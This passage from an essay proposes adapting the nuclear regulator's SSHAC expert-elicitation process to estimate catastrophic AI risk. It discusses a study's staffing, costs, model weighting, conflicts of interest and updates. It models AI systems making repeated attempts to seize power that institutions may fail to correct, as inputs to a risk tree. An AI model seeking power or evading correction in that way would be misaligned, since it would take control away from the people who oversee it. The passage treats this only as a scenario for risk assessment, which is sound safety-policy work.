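A regulator who has promised to act when the mean reaches 5% would therefore wait under the first version and act under the last, even though no one had learned anything new about AI. The integrators would have to decide how far the camps' models belong together, and they would need to give written reasons for that decision, just as they would for any weight.

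### What a Level 3 study would require

The NRC grades SSHAC studies from Level 1 to Level 4, with more participants and more interaction at the higher levels. After the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked the owners of US nuclear plants to reassess their seismic hazard, and every plant is now covered by a Level 3 study.

Such a study starts with a *sponsor*, who pays for the work, owns the result and may set the schedule, but stays out of the technical decisions. Sponsors of seismic studies usually have to satisfy a regulator. For example, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2013) describes a study of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State that would also help a nearby power plant meet an NRC requirement for Level 3 procedures. An AI study would need a government, a foundation or a group of AI developers to volunteer as sponsor. Developers could easily afford it, but they would then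 own an assessment of their own products.

A project manager would spend at least half their time on the study. The participants normally begin with a written plan, and for Idaho National Laboratory (2019), the people who would perform the study helped write it. A seismic study has two teams of integrators, one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion, of at least five people each. For AI, machine-learning researchers and forecasters could form a team for pace and goals. The team for correction would need people who know how companies and governments have handled past technological failures.

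The integrators would hold at least four working meetings and three workshops. The first workshop would cover the available data and the most important issues. At the second, proponents from both camps would defend their models under questioning, but they would have no say in the weights.

A review panel, ideally of five people, would challenge the draft tree at the third workshop. The panel would decide whether the team had considered all the relevant models and justified its choices, but its members wouldn't have to agree with the weights. The study would be complete only when the panel confirmed in a closing letter that the team had done both.

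The NRC's guidance says that cost and duration rise sharply from Level 2 to Level 3, but it gives no figures. For a rough estimate, suppose the study lasts 18 months and ten integrators each spend a third of their time on it. The project manager, a database manager and an analyst each spend half their time, and five reviewers each spend a tenth. That comes to eight person-years, or $2.4 million at $300,000 per person-year. Travel, workshops and fees for outside experts might bring the total to about $3 million. These inputs are guesses, but the total is clearly far more than a survey costs and a very small fraction of what developers spend on AI.

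### Outliers and the shape of the tree

At Livermore, one ground-motion expert disagreed with the four others, so it was at least clear whose model needed checking. In AI, each camp has respected researchers or forecasters, and each could call the other the outlier. Counting the experts in each camp wouldn't help, because the organisers choose how many to invite from each.

The integrators would have to judge the models instead of the people. Under the NRC's rules, they must leave out any model they consider indefensible, and must not give it a small weight just to appear inclusive. The rule makes sense, since even a small weight can change the mean considerably. If our integrators rejected the concerned model of goals, the mean would be 0.7%. Giving that model a weight of 5% would raise the mean to 1.0%, an increase of more than half. If they rejected the sceptical model instead, the mean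 would be 8.3%. Deciding which models are defensible could therefore change the answer twelvefold. The team should publish the result both ways, so that readers can see how much depends on that decision.

Seismologists also agree on how to structure the problem, whereas AI risk has no agreed structure. An earthquake starts at a source, its waves travel along a path, and the ground at the site responds. The NRC thinks other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanoes, share this structure, but it offers no detailed guidelines for them because too few people have tried the process on them.

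Our tree treats correction as a single test that institutions pass or fail. Institutions might instead face ten separate attempts to seize power, any one of which would cause catastrophe if uncorrected. If the attempts are independent, a 10% chance of failing each time becomes a 65% chance of failing at least once, and a 50% chance becomes near certainty. The tree's mean then rises from 4.5% to 12.3%, a bigger change than any in the table of variations. A team could include both structures as branches, but only if it had thought of both.

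It would surely miss others. Jackson and colleagues report specialists' concern that many current AI risk models give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. If a regulator broadened our event to include misuse, and misuse added an independent 1% risk to every path, the mean would rise to 5.4% and the median to 2.5%. Leaving 10% of the weight unassigned, to allow for unknown routes, would turn the original mean into a range from 4.0% to 14.0%. Seismic teams face a milder form of this problem. The NRC warns them that published models alone may not span the full range of possibilities, and it allows them to build new ones.

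### Scores, stakes and thresholds

Performance weighting would help least with the branching points that most affect the result, because short-range questions about AI progress bear mainly on pace, which has the smallest effect. The NRC points out that even in seismology, no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the range of defensible interpretations, and that the SSHAC process would be unnecessary if such a test existed.

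Because so few tests are available, an AI study would depend heavily on the integrators' impartiality, which is harder to secure than in seismology. Many of the people who understand frontier AI systems best work for the companies that sell them, and may own shares in them. Others have built careers on warning about AI or on dismissing the warnings. The NRC allows people with conflicts of interest to take part, but it asks teams to document the conflicts, advises against letting one organisation dominate, and requires the team's leader to remove anyone who keeps favouring one side. Those rules work best when most of the team has no stake in the answer.

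Seismic teams also try to avoid *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number you have already seen. Their analysts can scale early results so that the integrators see which choices matter without seeing the hazard itself. An AI team could likewise look only at ratios until it had fixed its weights. But many AI experts have already stated a probability of doom in public, and they could easily work out which weights would reproduce it.

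A Level 4 study might handle this better, because each expert or small team builds a separate tree and a facilitator then combines them. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reliable, and most sponsors choose Level 3 because it is easier to manage. For AI, the separate trees would be worth the extra work, because readers could see how much the choice of integrators mattered. For example, if the integrators' weights on the concerned model of goals ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, their means would range from 2.9% to 6.0%.

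A nuclear engineer can take the shaking with a 10,000-year return period from a seismic hazard study and design for it, and the regulator can accept the study, accept it with exceptions, or reject it. AI regulators have set no comparable number. According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but doesn't define those methods. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold covers how severe an event must be, but not how probable it may be before a developer has to stop. Without an acceptable probability, a regulator can't use a study to judge whether 4.5% is too high, and nobody has decided whether the mean or a fractile should count.

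Some decisions don't need a threshold. Two models can disagree about the total risk and still rank safeguards in the same order. Specialists at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought this ranking might matter more than accurate totals. In our tree, a safeguard that halves the chance of failed correction halves the risk on every path, whichever camp is right. A funder choosing between equally expensive safeguards could compare the share of risk that each removes without settling whether the total risk is 20% or 0.12%.

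### Keeping the result current

US Department of Energy nuclear facilities must review their hazard assessments at least every ten years, according to Idaho National Laboratory (2016). Earthquake hazard changes slowly, so most updates reflect new data or better models. AI systems change so quickly that an 18-month study would span several generations of them, and the evidence from its first workshop could be out of date by the third.

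The NRC's rules for updating are a partial answer. A small team first does a Level 1 study using the new information and compares it with the existing study. If only one component has changed, such as the catalogue of past earthquakes, the team can revise that component and keep the rest. An AI team could likewise change its weights on pace after a surprising capability result and recalculate the tree in minutes. Agreeing on the new weights and getting them past the reviewers would take longer.

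A fixed schedule is poorly suited to these updates. The specialists at the workshop generally preferred updates triggered by events, such as the release of a much more capable system, a new kind of attack, or evidence against one of the model's assumptions. At the current pace, such events could occur several times a year, and the first revision might well be due before the panel had signed off the original study. Some events would affect more than one weight. For instance, if AI systems began doing most of the correction of other AI systems, the branching points for goals and correction would no longer be separate questions, and the team would have to redraw the tree. A sponsor would therefore need to pay for a standing team and panel.
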